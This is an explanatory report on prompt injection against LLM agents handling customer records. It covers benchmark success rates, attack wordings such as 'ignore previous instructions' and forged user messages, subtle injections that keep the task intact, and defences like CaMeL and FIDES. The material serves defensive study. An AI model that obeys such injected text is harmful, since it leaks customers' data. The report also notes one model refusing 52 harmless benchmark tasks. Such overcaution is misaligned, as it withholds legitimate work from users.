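OWASP's 2026 list provides the broadest count. Earlier editions relied on a vote among people who work in AI security. For the new one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents involving language models from public vulnerability databases, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains. Of these, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter:

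score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

Prompt injection came first in the vote. On the number of incidents alone, it would not have made the top ten.

Injection could still finish first because of the weighting. If both parts of the score run from 0 to 1, a risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75, though OWASP's scoring may be more complicated. To beat that, a risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote above 0.67. Injection's first place therefore mostly reflects how worried practitioners are.

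The vote and the incident count agreed about sensitive information disclosure. They differed most on misinformation, meaning false output that people or software act on, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by number of incidents.

OWASP attributes injection's low count to a "defense effect": companies with good security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks end up in public databases. On this view, the count understates the danger because it leaves out failed attacks and the money companies spent stopping them. Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

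Another explanation is that few criminals have tried. Someone who wants customer records can already buy stolen passwords or look for unpatched software, as the card thief's 27 victims show. To use an injection, he has to guess which companies have an agent that reads their forms, what it can search and how it can send data out. Many companies have only recently given agents this access, so there may have been few targets.

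The count can't settle the matter, because it combines several unknown quantities:

recorded injections = attempts × success rate × share discovered × share recorded as injections

OWASP attributes the small number of recorded cases to a low success rate, but another possible explanation is that there are few attempts. If attackers made 100,000 attempts and 0.1% succeeded, there would be 100 thefts, the same number as if they made 200 attempts and half succeeded. If companies discovered one in ten of those thefts and recorded half of the discovered ones as injections, the databases would contain five cases either way.

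In the first situation, a shop with weak defences faces constant attacks that only better-protected companies are stopping, so it is probably losing records already. In the second, it may not have been attacked yet, but about half of the attacks would work once they came.

The demonstrations only modestly support OWASP's explanation. Protective features were on in the ServiceNow test, in PromptArmor's second run and in ShareLeak, and the attacks still worked. If ordinary business agents had defences strong enough to account for the low count, researchers should have had more trouble. But researchers publish their successes and say much less about failed attempts. In the email contest, detectors flagged about seven in eight otherwise successful attacks, which suggests that good defences stop many attacks. That result is more relevant to companies with several detectors installed than to a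 salesperson who has just built an agent.

The last term in the equation could also be small. ShareLeak and Zenity's first attack were both prompt injections, but ShareLeak's CVE entry lists it as an "information disclosure" vulnerability, and Microsoft put Zenity's attack in the same category. Anyone who sorted incidents by the vendor's label would count both under OWASP's second risk instead of its first. PipeLeak reportedly didn't qualify for a CVE entry. Behaviour that a vendor considers intended, as ServiceNow did, is also unlikely to appear in a vulnerability database. Some of the gap between the vote and the count may therefore come from how vendors describe these attacks, though the amount depends on how OWASP's reviewers handled such cases.

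Counting attempts, including failed ones, would help to separate the two explanations. Researchers can scan public web pages for planted instructions, and a company can search its old leads and tickets, as Salesforce's customers were advised to do after ForcedLeak. If the shop found hostile text in one form entry in a thousand, it would know that attackers were already trying. If it found none in several years of entries, it would have some reason to think that they had not yet started, although a search for suspicious wording could miss a polite request from someone posing as a business partner.

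## How well do current models resist these attacks?

The best current models resist nearly all standard injections, while some others resist almost none. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models for safety and security risks, measured how often indirect injections took control of different models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the rates as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Success rates are easier to measure than the number of attacks on real companies because researchers can run the attacks themselves, but the results depend heavily on how they run them.

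### What does an attack success rate measure?

A tester gives an agent an ordinary task, places an injection where the agent will read it, and checks whether the attacker's goal came about. The attack success rate is

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

For the shop, the task might be to summarise the open tickets, and the attacker's goal might be an email to an outside address containing a customer's phone number. If such an email goes out in 12 of 1,000 runs, the rate is 1.2%.

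That figure applies to one model, one task and one goal. The same model might fail far more often if the attacker's goal were only to add an odd sentence to the summary. A useful test report therefore includes the model, the task, the goal, the number of attempts and whether any detector was running.

The same model can resist attacks much better in one task than in another. The technology news site VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model that newer ones have replaced. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

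The meaning of a success rate also depends on what the tester counts. UA.News describes Gray Swan's 2.3% figure as the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks", which could mean either the average for a single attack or the chance that at least one of the 15 works. In the first case, someone who tries all 15 has up to about a 29% chance of success, assuming that the attempts are independent. In the second, a single attack succeeds only about 0.15% of the time.

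Small tests can't establish that a rate is very low. Suppose an agent resists all of n attempts. The highest true success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 40 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 7%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

An agent could also score 0% by refusing to do anything. Good tests therefore report how often the agent completed the user's task during an attack, a measure researchers call utility under attack.

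### The latest figures

Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's test, closely followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%. Claude models were not far behind. Models whose weights anyone can download generally did worse than closed ones, which matters to a shop that wants to run its own model, perhaps to use a detector that reads hidden states. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has developed other safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose model did worst in this test.

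OpenAI published figures for its GPT-6 Sol model on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. This means that 1 in 10,000 direct injections succeeded, compared with 287 in 10,000 indirect ones. The direct-injection figure is more relevant to the shop's public chat, and the indirect-injection figure is more relevant to the employee's agent that reads tickets.

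Anthropic tests its Claude models with attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, achieved the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan.

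| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, indirect, 15 attacks | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, indirect, 15 attacks | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, indirect, 15 attacks | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect | 2.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, adaptive attacks in coding | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, adaptive attacks in coding | 2.09% |

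Only rows from the same test can be compared. Fable 5's 0.41% doesn't mean that it resists injections better than Gemini 4 Argon, because the two models faced different attacks during different tasks. Neither figure can be used to predict how well a customer-service assistant would resist, because an injected request for an address would resemble its ordinary work.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer to the shop's situation. It tests leading models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the attackers' goals include stealing data. PromptArmor says its attacks succeed against models from every provider and that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate against that model seems to contradict the second claim. PromptArmor bases its tests on attack chains it has found in the real world, so the benchmark is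 better evidence that a determined attacker can still succeed than of how often an ordinary attacker would.

### What happens when an attacker tries again?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With a 1% success rate, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

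| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a real gain, particularly if the shop notices repeated failures, but a thousand attempts would still be only 5% of the shop's chats on an ordinary day.

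Real attempts aren't independent, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success by the tenth attempt and near certainty by the 200th. According to VentureBeat, the actual rate by the 200th was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have used as few as 14 scenarios.

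The formula goes wrong because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If p varies between targets, the average chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

where E means the average over targets. This is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average p, and it can be far lower. Suppose that the average success rate is 1%. If every company's assistant fails 1% of the time, 100 attempts on any one of them have a 63% chance of success. If instead one assistant in 100 always fails and the other 99 never do, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen company succeed only 1% of the time.

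The shop can't tell from a published average which kind of assistant it has. To find out, it would have to attack its own assistant, using the shop's system prompt, tools and tickets, and repeat each attack many times. Even that may overstate the assistant's resistance, because attackers who adapt succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks does.

### Does "ignore previous instructions" still work?

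Many researchers test agents with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office worker's email and calendar, a bank account, travel bookings and a Slack workspace. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. The office part, for example, pairs each of 40 tasks with each of 14 goals, for a total of 560 cases. The software checks separately whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

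Debenedetti and colleagues tested four wordings of a prompt injection on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. One presented the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list, another told the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and a third came from an older benchmark, InjecAgent. These three each worked in about one case in twenty. The fourth was written as an important message from the user, addressed to the model by name, and worked in roughly half of cases.

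The plain override phrase was about a tenth as effective as a false claim about who was speaking. This fits the role-confusion study's finding that agents obey injected text more often when they mistake it for the user's. Developers have also been able to train their models on the override phrase since 2022, so it may be the form of attack that models recognise best.

AgentDojo's original attacks are now too easy for good models. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, against one randomly chosen attack for each of the 40 office tasks. None succeeded, and the model completed all 40 of the users' tasks. The researchers then used another model to rewrite the cases, and 7 of the 40 new attacks succeeded.

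The rewriting followed a classification of indirect injections along nine dimensions. Damianakis and Psounis classify how an attacker builds the text. Chang and colleagues instead look at how an injection relates to the user's task and to the system that reads it, because these relations affect which defences can stop it.

| Dimension | One form | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system distrusts it | The system trusts it |
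| Fragmentation | All in one place | Split between several inputs |
| Visibility | The user can see it | Hidden from the user's view |
| Readability | Plain to a human reader | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | Always applies | Applies only in certain circumstances |
| Lasting change | Affects only this session | Changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
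| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only what it says or the details of an action |
| User's task | Disrupts it | Leaves it intact |

The new attacks were conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at the content of the agent's replies or actions. In one of the team's examples of a content-only attack, a line in an invoice makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. The agent only summarises the invoice, as the user asked, so checking which tools it calls would not reveal the attack.

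A documented attack on a command-line assistant used a similar approach to steal customer data. An instruction in a spreadsheet cell took effect when the user asked about a particular customer. The model then put information from other customers' rows into its answer, encoded so that displaying the answer made the terminal send that information out in a DNS lookup, without the model calling a tool to do so.

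Older models did worse than Luna on the new cases:

| Model, with no added defence | Original 40 attacks | New 40 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 45% |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 40 attacks, each run once. Luna's 17.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 32%. The new cases also have different goals from the old ones, and some may be easier to achieve. Getting an agent to misreport a number is probably easier than getting it to email a file to a stranger. The experiment does show that 0% on AgentDojo's original attacks is weak evidence of resistance to attacks that blend in with the task.

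An override phrase falls under the last of the nine dimensions. Chang and colleagues call an attack "task disrupting" if it tells the agent to abandon the user's task, and "task preserving" if the user still gets a correct result. They wrote examples of both but did not measure whether task disruption affects an attack's success. Three of the six publicly documented attacks they examined were task disrupting.

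A thief benefits if the model still completes the assigned task, because an employee who asks for a summary and doesn't get one may investigate.

Existing benchmarks cover these subtler attacks poorly. Nine dimensions with two forms each give 144 pairings of forms from different dimensions, and 19 of them (13%) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks the team examined. Of the 36 pairings that combine two less common forms, such as a hidden injection that also changes the agent's memory, 15 were missing from all nine. A model or filter can therefore score very well without being tested on the type of attack that a particular company should worry about.

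### Tests set in customer service

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested direct injections by customers who wanted something they weren't entitled to, such as a refund. The benchmark has 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of service, including airlines, hotels, banks and shops. Five models, all since superseded, each wrote one reply to every script. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then each scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the attack. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

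| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 more than twice as often as against the older GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Success rates varied even more by service. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the airline assistant, 13–17% on the shopping hotline and two similar services, and 2–6% on the healthcare portal and two others. Each service had only about ten scripts, so the airline's scripts may just have been more persuasive.

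Instruction manipulation was the least effective of five families of technique, at 10.2%. Zhang's methods section gives "ignore previous instructions" as an example of this family, but the results section labels it "prompt leakage", so it is less certain that these scripts were mainly override phrases. Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts worked best, at 26.2%. Both judges ranked the five families in the same order.

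None of the assistants had tools or access to customer records, so no script could have extracted a stranger's address. A reply that promised a refund counted as a success even though no money could move. Zhang also scored only the first reply, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens when a customer keeps arguing. It measures how readily a model abandons a company's policy in conversation, which is relevant to the shop's privacy sentence, but it doesn't test data theft.

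CRMArena-Pro, a 2025 Salesforce benchmark, tests agents on 19 kinds of sales and service task in a realistic CRM with invented data, including customer records. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received all the details in one message, and about 35% when they had to ask the user for missing ones.

The researchers also asked the agents for information they should have kept confidential, such as other customers' personal data. The agents almost never refused on their own. Adding confidentiality rules to the prompt made them refuse more often, but they tended to do worse at their ordinary tasks.

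These requests politely asked for someone else's information without telling the agents to ignore their instructions, so they were not injections. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But the result shows that resisting injection and keeping records confidential are separate abilities, and most published scores measure only the first.

### How do developers train models to resist?

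Developers teach models to resist these attacks mainly by changing their training examples. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace described instruction-hierarchy training. They generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message either fitted the operator's instructions or conflicted with them. The model learned to follow both when they were compatible, and otherwise to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For the shop, one example might pair the privacy rule with a customer's request for a shorter reply, which the model should grant, and another with a demand to drop the rule, which it should ignore.

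StruQ ("structured queries") is a method from the same year designed for indirect injections. It puts the instruction and the data in separate sections marked by reserved tokens, and software removes any imitation of those tokens from the data. The model is then trained on examples in which the data section sometimes contains an extra instruction, and the correct answer always responds only to the real instruction.

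In StruQ, the model sees only the right answer. SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, adds the wrong answer for comparison. Each training example has an input x containing an injection, a good answer y⁺ that does what the user asked, and a bad answer y⁻ that obeys the injection. Training reduces the quantity

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

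Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability before training, β is a constant that sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. L falls when training makes the good answer more likely, or the bad one less likely, than in the original model. The model therefore learns both to give the right answer and to avoid obeying the injection.

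Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B in this way and released the result as Meta SecAlign-70B. In tests by Chang and colleagues, it resisted all 40 original AgentDojo attacks but failed against 17.5% of the new ones. The ordinary Llama model failed against 25%, so the training may have prevented three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gain was probably modest in part because SecAlign's training injections came from other, unrelated examples. A model that learns to ignore out-of-place instructions may still follow one that fits the user's task.

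The variety of attacks a model is trained on seems to matter more than their number. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers used two automated tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

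The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, failing in 19 of 40 tasks at its weakest, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. These rates are high by design, because the test used tasks where simple attacks had already beaten the original model. The difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four setups. The researchers think that each tool had found a few tricks and kept rewording them. Both tools included a check for variety, but it compared wording, and one tool had passed it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

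The team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. When the attacker could rewrite an injection about 250 times, attacks still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

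Resistance training can make agents so cautious that they stop working whenever they see suspicious text. PIPETTE seems to have avoided this, since Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after training, compared with 62% before. In one test, a separate detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but it threw out every document it flagged, along with the information the agent needed. As a result, the agent completed only 16% of the users' tasks.

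## What protects the records when the model is fooled?

Even the best models sometimes follow an injection, so a company also has to plan for its own model doing so. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. For agents, OWASP recommends fewer tools, each with fewer functions and permissions.

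Limits on what a lookup can return don't depend on recognising an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple overrides. A lookup that can return only one customer's record is equally safe against both kinds of attack.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so they look for narrower agents that can.

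### Limits on what the assistant can fetch

For the shop's public chat, the most effective measure is restricting lookups to the logged-in customer's records. The same restriction has to cover tools that make changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user could otherwise get a badly built chatbot to process a return of somebody else's order.

The customer's own record is still at risk. An attacker might persuade her to paste a block of text into the chat, perhaps by promising a discount. The assistant then fetches her record, as it should, but puts her details into a link or the address of an image. The shop can prevent this by not displaying links to unknown sites or images from them.

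The employee's agent needs a different version of the rule, because employees are allowed to see many customers' records. When an employee opens a ticket, the server can restrict the agent's lookups to the customer who wrote it. This is weaker than requiring the customer to log in, since anyone can type someone else's email address into a public form.

The shop can also limit what each call returns. Most delivery questions need only the order's status and expected date, so the lookup doesn't have to return a phone number. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives the example of a lookup agent that an attacker tricks into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. If the tool returns only the fields needed for the summary, the agent has no raw records to send.

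If each call returns only one record and each chat allows only three calls, a hijacked chat on the shared account could expose at most 3 records instead of 2,000. If 2% of attempts succeed, copying the whole database would take about 3.3 million attempts instead of 5,000. The shop handles 3.3 million chats in about 167 days. Limiting how many requests one visitor can make would slow the attacker further, though they could get around the limit by opening several accounts.

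These caps protect the database as a whole much better than they protect any particular person, because someone looking for a former partner's new address needs only one record.

### Limits on where data can go

An operator can also give the agent a list of approved destinations and block everything else. Salesforce did this after ForcedLeak, but SalesBleed still got data out through DNS lookups. The block therefore has to cover all network traffic, including DNS lookups, as well as the links and images in a reply.

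Another weakness of a destination list is that it doesn't restrict what the agent sends. The shop's employee agent has to be able to email anyone who writes a ticket, including an attacker. If the attacker gets the agent to put his neighbour's address in the reply, the list won't block the email, because he is an approved recipient.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested a stricter rule. A model given only the user's request first lists the actions that will send or change something. The agent then reads whatever it needs, but it can't add to the list. Before each action, ordinary code checks that the recipient, amount or other target appears exactly in the user's request. If an employee asks the agent to email a summary to the warehouse and gives the address, the agent can email only that address.

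None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded. But the rule doesn't restrict the text of a message, so an injection could still put false information into the email to the warehouse. When an employee asks the agent to "reply to the customer", the rule also requires it to ask her to confirm the address it found, because her request didn't contain one.

### Human confirmation

Asking an employee to approve each email would stop many thefts, provided she reads what she approves. If the shop's agents write 2,000 emails a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, she would need more than eleven hours to check a day's emails, nearly all of them harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful reader can miss data if an attacker has made the agent encode it in invisible characters.

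Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested ways to ask for approval less often. They ran agents on the AgentDojo benchmark and counted the approvals needed for the tasks the agents completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals per run. When software tracked which data was untrusted and asked only if an action broke a security rule, it needed 32.4. A design that also hid untrusted text from the model needed 18.8 and completed a similar share of tasks.

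Their own design, Prudentia, makes the agent aware of the rules so that it can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. But if the user misses an injection in that email, the agent will trust the injection too.

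An approval screen is more useful if ordinary software fills it in. The employee should see the recipient's address and the name of the customer whose record the email contains, taken directly from the CRM. A description written by the hijacked model could be as misleading as the email itself.

### Separate agents for reading and acting

A company can also split the work so that no single agent has all three of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Pylon, which sells customer-support software, gives its agents different powers. The agents that investigate a problem need a person's approval before they reply to a customer.

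Pylon considered letting an investigating agent hand a summary to another agent, which would send it without review. It rejected the idea because the summary could carry an injection from one agent to the other, much as in PromptArmor's sales chain.

The split is safer if the reading agent can return only a few kinds of answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one pattern in which a separate model reads each document and answers yes or no to a question such as "Is this an invoice?" At worst, a malicious document causes the model to misclassify it.

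The shop's reading agent could return a category, such as "late parcel" or "refund", and an eight-digit order number. The acting agent would never see the customer's sentences. An injection could change the category or the order number, but it couldn't send the acting agent a request to search the CRM. Many tickets don't fit this format, though. When a customer reports a damaged table, for example, somebody in the warehouse needs her description.

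### How CaMeL handles a support ticket

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, lets an agent pass such text along without obeying it. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using two models. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan and tracks where every value came from, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

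Suppose an employee asks the agent to answer the delivery question in ticket 4182. The ticket's author has given his neighbour's order number and added an instruction to email him the whole customer list. The privileged model sees only the employee's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4182)
number = ask_quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", ticket)
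order  = look_up_order(number)
send_email(ticket.sender, order.delivery_details)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the ticket, tagged as coming from outside. In the second line, the quarantined model reads the ticket, including the instruction about the customer list. Even if the instruction fools the model, the model can only return a value for `number`. The program has no line that fetches the customer list, and the quarantined model can't add one.

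The attacker may still get the neighbour's delivery details with her order number. The third line fetches her order, and the fourth would send him the details. The privileged model planned every step, so a fixed plan alone wouldn't prevent the leak.

CaMeL handles this with its tags, which record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the call and the tags on its inputs. The shop's policy might allow an order's details to go only to employees and the customer who placed the order. The ticket's author is neither, so the interpreter blocks the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar case in which an injection changes a recipient's address and the policy stops the data from being sent there.

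Nikolaou and colleagues added a check before the plan runs. Their software follows every path through the plan and looks for a violation, such as a message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. If it finds one, it sends the privileged model a description of that path, and the model tries to write a better plan. The shop would then find out about a forbidden email before running any lookups.

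Even with CaMeL, a hostile ticket can still make the quarantined model misreport what a customer wants, and the employee may act on the mistake. The protection also depends on the policies, since a shop that allowed emails to any ticket's author would have leaked the neighbour's details.

### How protection can fail between agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising gap in a system the researchers built from three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a third agent, which could send Slack messages and emails. An instruction hidden in the database made the third agent also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

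CaMeL worked as designed inside each agent. The protection failed when the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model processed the hidden instruction as trusted text and added an extra email to its plan.

To fix this, the team sent instructions and data separately. The coordinating agent tells the third agent to send "the provided content" and attaches the summary as a variable, which the third agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter blocks any request whose wording depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the new rule.

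These results came from tests without policies on where data could go, so they show only that the attacks failed to add actions to a plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences, for example when an untrusted value decides which branch of the program runs. Even if the design is sound, the software that implements it may have bugs.

A partial copy of CaMeL may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version on agents that run commands on a computer. This version checked commands against a policy based on the user's request but left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. It did not measurably reduce successful attacks. The paper limits that conclusion to its own adaptation.

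### Labels that travel with the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels every piece of data an agent handles. One label shows whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces is untrusted if any of them was untrusted, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read all of them:

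R(combined) = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

In the shop, employees and the ticket's author may read the ticket. Employees and the neighbour may read the neighbour's record. Only employees may read a summary that draws on both, and the summary is also untrusted.

FIDES then applies two rules. The agent may take an action with real consequences, such as issuing a refund, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The agent may send data only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. For tools that only send data, meeting either rule is enough. An employee can therefore have the agent send a customer's address to a new courier who isn't on the list, as long as the agent hasn't read untrusted text that might have influenced the request.

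Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send her manager a summary of recent emails about a project. One of the emails says to ignore previous instructions and send the top message in her mailbox to an outside address. The email is untrusted, so an agent that has read it may not send anything to that address.

Rules that restrict an agent once it has read untrusted text would take away most of an ordinary support agent's powers as soon as it opened a ticket. FIDES avoids this by storing the text in a variable that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planner can choose its next step after each result. It can also read the variable if it has to, but the rules then treat everything it does afterward as influenced by untrusted text.

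FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but only when its policy checks were on. Attacks succeeded without the checks because labels on data don't protect it unless software enforces them.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that use a web browser. Whenever a model had read untrusted text, the researchers let the attacker choose its output, as though every injection had worked. They ran 56 attacks on five recent models in a set of 28 mock websites, and none succeeded.

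The method needs accurate labels from the people who run each website. Its reader lists also name only the user and whole websites, not individual people on those sites. If a label allows the helpdesk website to receive a customer's address, an agent might paste that address into an attacker's ticket, much as in the ServiceNow test. To prevent this, the shop would need labels that name individual customers.

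### When the attacker is the customer

Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume an honest user, so direct injection is outside their scope. In the shop's public chat, CaMeL's privileged model would treat any user's request as trusted. If a user asked for a neighbour's address and the tools allowed it, the model would write a program to fetch it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this situation in a case study of a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about products and handles returns, installations and cancellations. They deal with other customers' data first, by requiring a login for such actions or by preventing the chatbot from reaching anyone else's data during the session. The rest of the case study covers data leaks from the customer's own account and customers who make the chatbot say something embarrassing.

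The simplest design uses a classifier to refuse questions that aren't about furniture. An attacker can get around it by putting a furniture question and an unrelated request in the same message, because the classifier makes only one decision about the whole text.

A stricter design compares each message with a list of approved requests and acts only on messages that are similar enough to one of them. An attacker may disguise his message as an approved request, but then the chatbot does something that was safe anyway. But this design also turns away honest customers whose questions nobody thought of.

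They also suggest removing the customer's message before the model writes its reply. The model first turns "Where is my sofa?" into a database query. It then starts again with only the cleaned-up query and the result, and writes the answer as a sentence. Any instruction in the customer's message, such as one to put the data in a web link, is gone by then. This protects the form of the reply, but the message can still influence which record the query retrieves, so the method can't replace the login.

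### Logs and alarms

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises companies that deploy agents to monitor them for unusual behaviour and keep logs that support an investigation. A log lets investigators see afterwards whose records the agent opened. It can't prevent an attack by itself, but it can limit the damage if an alarm automatically suspends the agent's access.

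Alarms based on total volume catch only large thefts, such as the bulk copying at WorkOS. Suppose the shop's agents normally open 2,000 records a day and the alarm goes off at 3,000. An attacker who took 900 a day would stay below the threshold and could copy the database in about 222 days.

Counting records per ticket works much better. If a typical ticket needs one customer's record, the shop can raise an alarm whenever one ticket leads the agent to open a third customer's record. An attacker taking 100 records through one ticket would set it off almost at once, even on a quiet day. The alarm would still miss a theft of one record, and it would occasionally interrupt an employee sorting out several orders for the same family.

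### What do the stronger designs cost?

A lookup fixed to the login needs no extra work from the model. CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program before it has seen the data, and some models do this badly:

| Test | Model | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attacks | Claude Fable 5, excluding refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% |
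| Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attacks | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attacks | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, no attacks | Average of 15 open models, most of them small | 59.4% | 24.9% |

The loss is smallest for the strongest models. Fable 5 was scored on only 45 tasks because it refused the other 52, probably mistaking the benchmark's harmless tasks for attacks. Its loss of 6.7 percentage points amounts to three tasks. The figures are for groups of agents that each used CaMeL. Adding the team's rule for messages between agents made no difference to Fable 5's score but reduced GPT-5.5's to 66.0%.

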